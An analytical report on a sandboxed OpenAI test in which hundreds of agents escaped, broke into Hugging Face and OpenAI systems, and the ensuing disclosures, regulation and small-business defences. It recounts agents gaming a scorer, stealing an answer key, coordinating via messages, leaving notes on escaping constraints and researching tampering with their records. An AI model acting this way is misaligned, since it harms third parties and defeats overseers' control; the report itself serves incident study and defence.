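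The refusals are hard to fix because the developers have a good reason for them. A request to explain how attack code works can come from a victim or a criminal who wants to improve it. If a developer relaxed its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be responding to an incident, criminals would make the same claim.

One alternative is vetted access, in which the developer checks who a security team is, then lets its account do work that the safeguards would normally block. The team gets a stronger model than it could download, since the best open-weight models have been some months behind, and it doesn't need to buy or maintain powerful computers. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model, which is some evidence that this can succeed, but few victims will have the developer's direct help.

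Vetted access also makes the defender dependent on the developer. The team has to get approval before an attack, and even then the developer might block some requests or have an outage during one. The evidence the team sends to the developer could contain passwords and customers' data, so the team would need to remove these first or have an agreement that covers them. Lee argues that a fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

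A self-hosted model avoids most of these problems but needs suitable computers and someone who can run it under pressure. Hugging Face had both, since running AI models is part of its business. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less memory than the full model but is still hard for an organisation without AI staff to run. The model also has to run on machines the attacker can't reach, or the attacker may be able to read the investigation or shut it down.

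For an organisation with its own security team, the self-hosted model is the better fallback because nobody outside can refuse the work during an attack. Vetted access is also worth having, for problems the self-hosted model is too weak to solve. An organisation that pays another company to handle incidents doesn't need to set up either, but it should ask which model that company would use if its usual one refused. In both cases, a useful test is to give the model real attack logs from an old incident, with the passwords removed, and check its answers against what investigators already know.

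## Telling those affected and the public

OpenAI and Hugging Face released details of the break-in in seven instalments over six weeks. Several corrected earlier ones, so a careful reader's understanding of the break-in depended a good deal on the date.

### 16 July: an unknown attacker

Hugging Face published its first notice three days after locking the agents out. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement but had not finished checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It still advised everyone with an account to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, which users could do without knowing who the attacker was.

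The company did not know which model had carried out the attack. It considered whether someone had defeated a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. Both explanations involved a person who wanted to break in, and nobody outside OpenAI had much reason to suspect that the attack came from a developer's own test.

The notice also said that AI-driven attack tools were "no longer theoretical". Hugging Face wrote this when it believed a hostile attacker had broken in. Hanslovan and others soon made the same point. After 21 July, the evidence still showed that agents could carry out such an attack, but no longer that an enemy was using them to do it.

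### 17 to 20 July: two investigations of one event

OpenAI read the notice and got in touch as a customer, worried about its own data. OpenAI dates this to 17 July in its technical report, but Willison dates it to 16 July, based on a talk the company gave in August.

The companies made the connection only on 20 July, when OpenAI reported stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of OpenAI's package service.

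OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found that address. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July and the two companies had compared technical details that day, they might have made the connection before the agents read OpenAI's secrets on 19 July. When a victim shares the addresses and account names it has found, other companies have a chance to recognise them.

### 21 July: OpenAI's first statement

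OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day. It described its unreleased model as "pre-release", which suggested that the model would soon go on sale. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* noted that the company had, the day before, described a separate incident in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A casual reader could easily have confused the two incidents.

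One sentence in the statement was particularly misleading. Just after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack, but most readers would conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face.

The statement gave no dates for the attack, no number of agents and no hint of trouble before July, so experts had to guess. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted to know whether a "top-level agent" had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its goals. OpenAI had not set up such a hierarchy, though the question would be sensible for ordinary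 agent software. The agents were supposed to work alone but found one another.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for companies to be more open about how they use AI internally, beyond the tests they run before a release. Greenblatt posted thirteen points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. By 29 July he was at OpenAI's offices as one of the outside investigators.

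### 27 to 29 July: dates, and two corrections

Hugging Face's technical timeline gave the public the first exact dates for the attack. The company released it on 27 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, was most struck by the intruder's caution. Whenever the intruder sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but not why, and it still thought hundreds of agents were a single agent.

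Hugging Face also had to correct its timeline. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agent got into the systems of Modal, the cloud company. On 29 July, Hugging Face quietly changed its text to make clear that the agent had got into a customer's application, not Modal's own systems. Anyone who read only the first version could still think that Modal had been hacked.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI clarified that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, correcting the impression that the model was about to go on sale. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on other services, and promised to notify the services' owners directly.

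OpenAI initially said in July that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That was accurate but narrow. The August report disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, had taken over the company's own package service on 19 July. OpenAI says this model was distinct from Astra, had different later training, and was not intended for release either. Still, a reader in July who wanted to know whether the next product had any connection with these events would have wrongly concluded that it had none.

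A day later, OpenAI announced that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its findings and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

### 5 August: the Black Hat talk

The public account changed most when OpenAI gave a short, last-minute presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, three weeks before its written report. OpenAI said that the agents had been exchanging messages and had broken into its own systems as well. It also said that the trouble, which had looked like an accident in one July test, had begun two months earlier, during training in May. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and this model could benefit from messages that earlier ones had left.

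Willison was at first unsure whether the speakers meant that the May run was training or testing. This matters because training can reinforce such behaviour. His timeline doesn't mention that staff saw the message board in late May, or the security alert of 27 June. In early August, a reader could still believe that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything until the package service failed on 4 July.

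CRN published Hanslovan's interview five days after the talk, although he had probably recorded it before the end of July.

### 26 August: the two long reports

OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the outside investigators' to 91. Together they described about 700 agents and an attempt to fool the scorer, where earlier accounts had described one or two agents and a theft of answers. They also revealed how much OpenAI's staff had seen before July.

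Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt, the instructions it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use as they are or rewrite. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions limited agents to the intended flaw, but outsiders can't check how clearly OpenAI worded that limit. The omission matters because changing the instructions and software made a large difference in OpenAI's later experiments.

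OpenAI also left out the reasons for its staff's decisions, so the public still doesn't know why the people on call on 27 June let the test continue.

The two reports published on the same day do not independently confirm each other. Both relied on data from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. Checking its claims was also outside their remit. The best outside check is Hugging Face's evidence, which covers the break-in itself but not the agents' motives or the events of May and June.

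### What the corrections mean for early statements

The first accounts correctly reported that a serious attack had happened and that software had chosen the steps. They were much less reliable about who was behind it, how many agents took part, the aim of the attack and when it began.

Hanslovan's narrowest claim, that autonomous hacking is real, depended only on the reliable part of the early disclosures. Later disclosures strengthened it by showing that the agents had also organised themselves. His claim that people can't keep up was more open to doubt. In July it seemed that OpenAI had had only days to react, but by late August it was clear that staff had seen signs for weeks.

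Public officials had the same problem. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general described a single agent that wanted "to steal an answer key" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also quoted a July Reuters report about an agent that had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. The report was probably an early account of the message exchange that OpenAI described two days after the letter. The errors mattered little, because the letter mainly demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, which made sense whatever the agents' motive was.

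### Who decides what outsiders may investigate

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against itself, including the alert its staff had set aside. It also let outside investigators read its agents' unedited reasoning. Few companies have allowed anything similar after a security failure.

METR had already set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal from late July. Independent researchers would lead such investigations or review them in depth, and they would look for the causes in training as well as describing what happened. METR expected this to take weeks or months. Its staff and Greenblatt got six days on site, and their access fell short in other ways:

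| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with small gaps, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |

Some critics don't consider the result independent, because OpenAI controlled the scope and the redactions and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. These critics would prefer something like an air-accident investigation, in which the airline doesn't control what the investigators examine or publish.

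The objection is strongest for the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, six days after the end of the period the investigators covered. This was arguably the more alarming of the two attacks, and no outsider who is free to publish has examined it. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

The critics' case is weaker against what Wijk and colleagues did report. They contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive and documented agents researching how to tamper with their own records. Neither finding flattered the company, so their findings on 7 to 13 July deserve a good deal of trust. OpenAI had not allowed them to examine training or 19 July, so the lack of findings on either is not reassuring.

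The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clément Delangue wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents then did. Such records would have shown what the prompt was in the Hugging Face breach. They can also contain stolen passwords and working attack methods, so the law would have to let companies remove those without letting them remove material just because it is embarrassing.

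### Victims who learned late

Hugging Face noticed the break-in without OpenAI's help, but others depended on OpenAI to tell them. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

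A similar case involved Anthropic, whose model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic reported the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The police told reporters that taking two months to detect and report the tip was "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

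A delay like this includes the time a developer takes to notice and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its agents were responsible, and announced it a day later. Because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, a strict reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by a day at most.

Medicare is the more useful comparison for a small organisation. A dental practice is unlikely to recognise an AI agent in its systems, and the agent's developer may not know it has anything to report.

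### What Alabama has asked for

Most breach-notification laws require the organisation that held the data to tell people about the breach. Here that was Hugging Face, which promised in its notice to contact affected parties "as required". Those laws were not written for the developer of an escaped agent, so American states have turned to other powers.

Besides demanding that OpenAI preserve records, the fifteen attorneys general told it to protect staff who reported wrongdoing and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General's later *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), signed on 20 August, orders OpenAI to answer sixteen requests by 14 September. The requests cover the names of everyone involved in the test, every system the agents touched, the losses anyone suffered, other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's models, and any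 employee who had raised concerns about the safety of testing.

The subpoena defines the break-in partly by OpenAI's web statement "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", and by Hugging Face's timeline as it stood on 19 August. Specifying the dates was a sensible precaution, since both companies had been revising their pages.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August that the state was investigating whether OpenAI had broken its Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer-protection laws. These laws are hard to apply here because OpenAI never sold the internal research model to consumers. The state might do better by arguing that OpenAI misled customers about how safely it works. KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman's admission that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our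 AI models". That sounds more like a mistake than a deception, though the internal documents may show otherwise. OpenAI has to give its answers only to the state, so the people affected may learn nothing from them unless Alabama sues or publishes what it receives.

### Whether the EU's AI Act applies

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to keep those models and their infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in.

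OpenAI has two possible defences. The Next Web points out that the duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the model that carried out most of the attack. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach, and some argue that this exemption covers the tests.

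The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an attack on another company's servers meets that description. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a test inside a sandbox, and that the limit applies to trials a company deliberately runs in the outside world. OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument for the internal research model. Its case is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public in July and which a small share of the attacking agents were running.

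The Commission has acted as if the law applies, though slowly. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was also hiring 38 more people. The Commission's new powers allow it to demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes (JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*, 2026).

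Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information by mid-October. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and the three organisations that an Anthropic model had entered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, adds that the companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. This gives some support to critics of voluntary disclosure.

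On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases could open in December, though the decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of 6 December, the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies and had not formally opened either case (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

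## Protecting a small business

A small firm can't count on an AI developer or a regulator to warn it of an attack in time, so it has to rely on its own precautions and on the companies it pays. Hanslovan told CRN that managed service providers would matter more as attacks became autonomous, and that "we've all been drafted". We can test both claims by working out what a firm without a security team, such as a dental practice with twenty staff, should do.

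### Whether small firms have been drafted

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from a period that ended in November 2025. According to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*, 96% of the known ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses. Being small is therefore no protection, though the figure doesn't show that criminals prefer such businesses, because more than 99% of businesses in the US and the UK are that size.

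Many of these attackers don't choose a victim first. An attacker may have a working password before knowing that it belongs to, for example, a dental practice. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes an explanation that many attacks are opportunistic. The victims' industry and revenue mattered less than whether they had compromised credentials (38%) or unpatched flaws in devices at the edge of their networks (29%).

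Hanslovan is right that everyone is involved, but this was already true before AI agents could hack. Agents mainly make it cheaper to look for victims. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs expected hackers to spend the next few months using agents to cut the cost of their existing operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. Resilience's *What OpenAI’s AI agent attack on Hugging Face means for defenders* argues that the conditions behind the July attack were nothing like what most defenders would face this year. In the autumn, British officials saw attackers exploiting old weaknesses, which supports both views. A small firm should therefore deal with its old passwords before worrying about zero-days.

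In the worst 2.5% of cases, a breach cost a small or medium-sized firm more than 7% of its revenue, according to Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026). For a practice with $2 million in annual revenue, that would be more than $140,000.

The six measures below are in order of priority for a firm starting with very little.

### 1. Find and replace exposed credentials

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face with 14 user credentials that anyone could have found in a public dataset. The owners could have made those credentials useless at any time by replacing them.

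A small firm should list every account that can reach its email, money, customer records, backups or remote access. It should close the accounts of people who have left and replace any password or key that staff have shared, reused or saved where others can read it. In *Small Business Cybersecurity Basics* (2026), an August webinar for small firms from the US standards agency NIST, an FBI speaker also warned about "service accounts nobody owns or monitors". Programs use these accounts to log in automatically, so an intruder can use one for months without anybody noticing.

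At the same webinar, the US cyber security agency CISA listed four essentials: strong passwords, software updates, training staff to spot fraudulent emails, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Multifactor authentication is well worth having, but it probably wouldn't have protected the credentials from July. Those were access tokens, which programs use to log in, usually without a second proof. A firm that has turned on multifactor authentication still needs to find and replace its old tokens.

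### 2. Limit what each account can do

In July, a stolen credential gave access to several of Hugging Face's clusters because its account had too many rights. Another stolen credential, which had narrower rights, let an agent reach only one server.

In a small firm, the owner often reads email from an account that has full control of every system, so one fraudulent message could give an attacker the same control. The owner should have a separate administrator account and use it only to change settings. Reception staff probably don't need permission to install software or export the whole customer list.

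Firms tend to neglect this job. Verizon found that companies supplying other organisations resolved half the cases of missing multifactor authentication in their cloud accounts within a month, but took almost eight months to resolve half the cases of weak passwords and badly set permissions.

### 3. Separate systems

OpenAI's sandboxes all relied on one package service, and the agents used it to get out. At Hugging Face, a stolen key let them join the internal network and reach code that outsiders couldn't. Important systems should therefore require their own login, even for requests from the office network.

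The FBI speaker warned against "flat" networks, in which every device can reach every other. A dental practice could put its patients' Wi-Fi, card machines and X-ray equipment on separate networks from its records. It should also take offline anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, such as an old test website or an unused remote login. The Modal customer had left an application open to anyone, and the agents used it as a base for four days.

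Backups need the most separation. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, and it can encrypt any backup that an infected computer can overwrite. At least one copy should be on a separate system with a different login, and somebody should regularly try restoring files from it.

Dividing a network into separate parts also gives defenders more time. In July, the agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face, but they might have needed only minutes on an undivided office network. Andrew Rubin, whose company Illumio sells software for separating networks, told Axios that organisations no longer have time to detect and respond to an attack before the damage is done, which was too pessimistic for the July attack.

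### 4. Patch quickly

Installing updates promptly might have helped OpenAI on 19 July, when, by its account, the agents took full control of one of its machines through a flaw that was already public. Doing so would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, because the flaws they used there had not been fixed by anyone.

A small firm can set most of its computers to update themselves, then spend its time protecting its accounts. In Verizon's report, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with the abuse of credentials, which used to be the most common way in. Those figures alone would put patching first, but they cover organisations of every size, including many that run complicated servers of their own.

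Updates for devices that face the internet directly, such as firewalls and remote-access devices, are an exception, and the firm should install them on the same day it starts replacing passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC also recommends starting with these devices and working inwards. The agency also advises replacing equipment that no longer gets updates if the firm can't bring it back into support, according to Computer Weekly.

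In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Companies told the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, that flaws are being found faster than they can respond, and that AI is adding to the pressure.

Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government, requires businesses to fix serious flaws within 14 days. In an open letter to business leaders in April, the government said the certificate is neither expensive nor difficult for most businesses to get, and that small organisations that get it can have free cyber insurance. The NCSC's *Cyber security advice for small to medium sized organisations* recommends starting with its free Cyber Action Toolkit, which breaks the early work into small steps.

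### 5. Have alerts answered at any hour

Official advice for small firms is weaker on monitoring. CISA leaves it out of its four essentials and recommends it only after the basics are in place. Cyber Essentials doesn't require anyone to watch for intruders either. ramsac's *The AI shift in cyber risk* lists five priorities that the NCSC and its partner agencies abroad have named for dealing with AI-driven attacks. One is to rehearse the response to an attack, and a firm that did this on a Saturday night would find out whether anyone was on duty.

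The July attack is a useful example. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Suppose a small firm's security software raised a clear alert at the same point in an attack that progressed at the same speed:

| When somebody acts | Delay | What the agents had by then |
|---|---|---|
| 17:07 on Saturday | 1 hour | Control of one server, and some stolen credentials |
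| 20:30 on Saturday | About 4½ hours | Several servers, and keys to the code store and internal network |
| 09:00 on Sunday | About 17 hours | High-level access across several clusters |
| 09:00 on Monday | About 41 hours | Keys to databases and cloud accounts, and copies of private code |

If a firm's staff don't check until Monday morning, the agents have about 41 hours, more than three times the 13 hours they needed to spread. Checking once a day is also too slow, because the agents have already spread by Sunday morning. Even on an ordinary weeknight, an office that closes at five and opens at nine is empty for 16 hours, which is still long enough for them to spread.

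The example assumes a clear alert at 16:07, which is optimistic because Hugging Face's own tools didn't connect the early signs soon enough. A dental practice also has far fewer systems for an intruder to get through.

Buying more software won't close this gap by itself. The FBI speaker's list of common mistakes included "security products nobody monitors", and many owners may not realise they have made that mistake. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 leaders of small and medium-sized firms, which found that they had basic tools but were overconfident about what those tools protect against.

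### 6. Decide who may shut things down

An alert does little good if the person who answers it can't act. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI is now setting out who may pause work, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. According to the FBI speaker, organisations often find out during an incident that nobody knows who has the authority to make decisions.

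A small firm can settle this on one printed page, which staff can still read if the computers are down. For example:

- The provider may isolate any one computer or suspend any one account without asking.
- Before disconnecting the whole office, it must call two named people. If neither answers within 15 minutes, it goes ahead.
- Only the owner may approve reconnecting the office.
- Nobody wipes a computer until an investigator has copied the evidence.

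The 15-minute rule suits a dental practice, which loses almost nothing if its network is off on a Saturday night. A false alarm on Monday morning could force it to cancel a day of appointments, but the owner is much more likely to answer the phone then. A care home would need a different rule because its residents may depend on the network at night.

Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, told Axios that security leaders should know whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast. A small firm can concentrate on shutting it down, because it needs to remove the intruder whether that is a person or an agent. McKerchar argues that the same signals reveal both kinds of intruder.

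### In-house staff, an MSP or a detection service

Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, and at least five to allow for holidays and sickness. A dental practice won't hire that many security analysts. It could ask an employee to carry a phone at weekends, but that person would need to understand the alerts and couldn't be available every night.

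An MSP is better placed to do the first four jobs because it already manages the accounts and updates and knows which computer runs the X-ray machine. But a contract for IT support may cover only office hours, and a small MSP has the same difficulty staffing nights as its customers do.

A managed detection service keeps analysts on duty around the clock and spreads the cost over many customers. Huntress has about $250 million a year in recurring revenue and protects about 270,000 businesses, so it receives an average of less than $1,000 a year from each, far below the cost of one analyst. The service can usually isolate a computer or suspend an account within minutes, but it monitors only the systems the customer has connected to it. Its analysts may also know little about how the business works, and somebody else will normally have to rebuild the computers and restore the files.

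Most firms without security staff should therefore have both an MSP, to handle prevention and repair, and a detection service, to cover nights and weekends. Many MSPs resell such a service, so the customer may still get only one bill. If a firm can't afford both yet, it should do the first four jobs before paying for monitoring, because keeping intruders out reduces the need to detect them.

### The case for MSPs

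Huntress sells this kind of protection, largely through MSPs, and says it has more than 11,000 partners. Hanslovan was therefore praising the companies that bring him customers, and an MSP that agreed with him might well buy his product.

His argument still has merit. CRN reported him as saying that MSPs' expertise and their visibility across customers become more critical. The point about expertise is stronger. If agents find old weaknesses sooner, the people who fix them matter more, and in many small firms only the MSP will do it. This reasoning does not depend on Huntress.

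Companies like Huntress benefit more than MSPs from seeing many customers, because a company monitoring 285,000 organisations will often see the start of a worldwide campaign, while an MSP with 50 customers seldom will. In his post for Huntress, Hanslovan wants attackers to "only get to try once" before the company uses what they did to protect everyone else. This depends on attackers repeating themselves. Those that British officials saw in the autumn were exploiting old weaknesses, so many of them probably do. Sharing is therefore valuable, but to get most of the benefit an MSP has to subscribe to a service like Huntress's or exchange information with others.

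### The Kaseya attack

The strongest argument against using an MSP is that one break-in can reach all of its customers. Kaseya makes software that MSPs use to manage their customers' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, as the Independence Day weekend began in the United States, a ransomware gang called REvil exploited a zero-day in that software to encrypt files on computers that MSPs managed.

Kaseya said the attack directly affected fewer than 60 of its customers but reached up to 1,500 businesses through them. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close about 800 shops because its tills stopped working. Coop wasn't a Kaseya customer, but one of its suppliers used the software.

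The small businesses affected could have done little to prevent this. They had no say in which tools their MSP used, and their computers were set up to accept instructions from those tools. The MSPs couldn't have installed a patch either, because Kaseya was still working on one. Kaseya told its customers to switch off their servers immediately, so MSPs had to decide whether to do that at the start of a holiday weekend.

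Human attackers needed a single flaw to reach hundreds of firms in the Kaseya attack. Agents could make such attacks more common by searching for flaws in many management tools at once. The ConnectWise attack is another sign that hostile groups see the value of these suppliers. Third parties such as suppliers and software makers played a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and the number of such breaches rose by 60% in a year. Those figures cover far more than MSPs, but they suggest that hiring another company brings its own risks.

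For most small firms, using an MSP is still worth the risk. Without one, a dental practice would probably have old passwords and missing updates all year round, and attackers look for those every day. Attacks on the scale of Kaseya are much rarer, and the practice can limit the damage from one by keeping a backup that the MSP's tools can't delete and an administrator account that the MSP doesn't control. Hanslovan is right that MSPs matter more, which also makes their own security more important.

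### "Humans in the lead"

Hanslovan told CRN, "There's no way a human's going to keep up with it", but his company's policy is to keep "humans in the lead", meaning that analysts direct the work. He contrasts this with the older idea of "humans in the loop", in which a person only signs off on what the machine has done.

The two statements are compatible if he meant that people can't investigate every alert themselves. Huntress describes an AI system called Athena that gathers evidence as soon as a warning appears and handles some clear-cut cases. The company says that its detections and AI fully handle many threats, and that analysts take the complex or unfamiliar ones. So in some cases no person decides anything during the attack, though people have decided in advance what the system may do.

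That arrangement is sensible, but it means that what he told CRN was too strong. It is also unclear how large the human role will remain, because Hanslovan wants Huntress to become an "autonomous, end-to-end security platform". When he criticizes vendors that rely only on AI, he is also criticizing his competitors.

ESET, which also sells security software, takes a similar view of people's role. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* argues that autonomous hacks make human oversight more important. However, OpenAI had human oversight on 27 June, and its staff let the test run. Oversight helps only if the people in charge have clear rules and can act in time. In the Saturday example, software could isolate the affected computer within a minute, and an analyst could check the evidence within the hour. The owner would then decide when to reconnect the computer.

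### Questions to ask a provider

The answers to these questions reveal more than a list of products:

- **Who answers an alert at three on a Sunday morning?** Ask how long the last ten serious alerts took, from the first warning to isolating the computer. A promise of "24/7 monitoring" may mean only that software is running.
- **What will you do without calling us?** The answer should match the firm's one-page plan.
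- **Which actions does your AI take without a person?** Ask how often the provider has had to reverse one.
- **How quickly do you patch devices that face the internet?** The provider should be able to show a list of those still waiting.
- **What could an attacker reach with one of your employees' accounts?** A good answer is a few customers for a limited time. "Everything" is a bad one.
- **If an attacker took over your management software tonight, how would you disconnect us?** The firm should also know whether it could restore its files without the provider's help.
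- **When would you tell us about a breach at one of your own suppliers?** The contract should give a deadline in hours.

A firm should also ask for proof that every account the provider uses to reach the firm's systems has multifactor authentication. Verizon found that only 23% of the third-party organisations it examined had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts.
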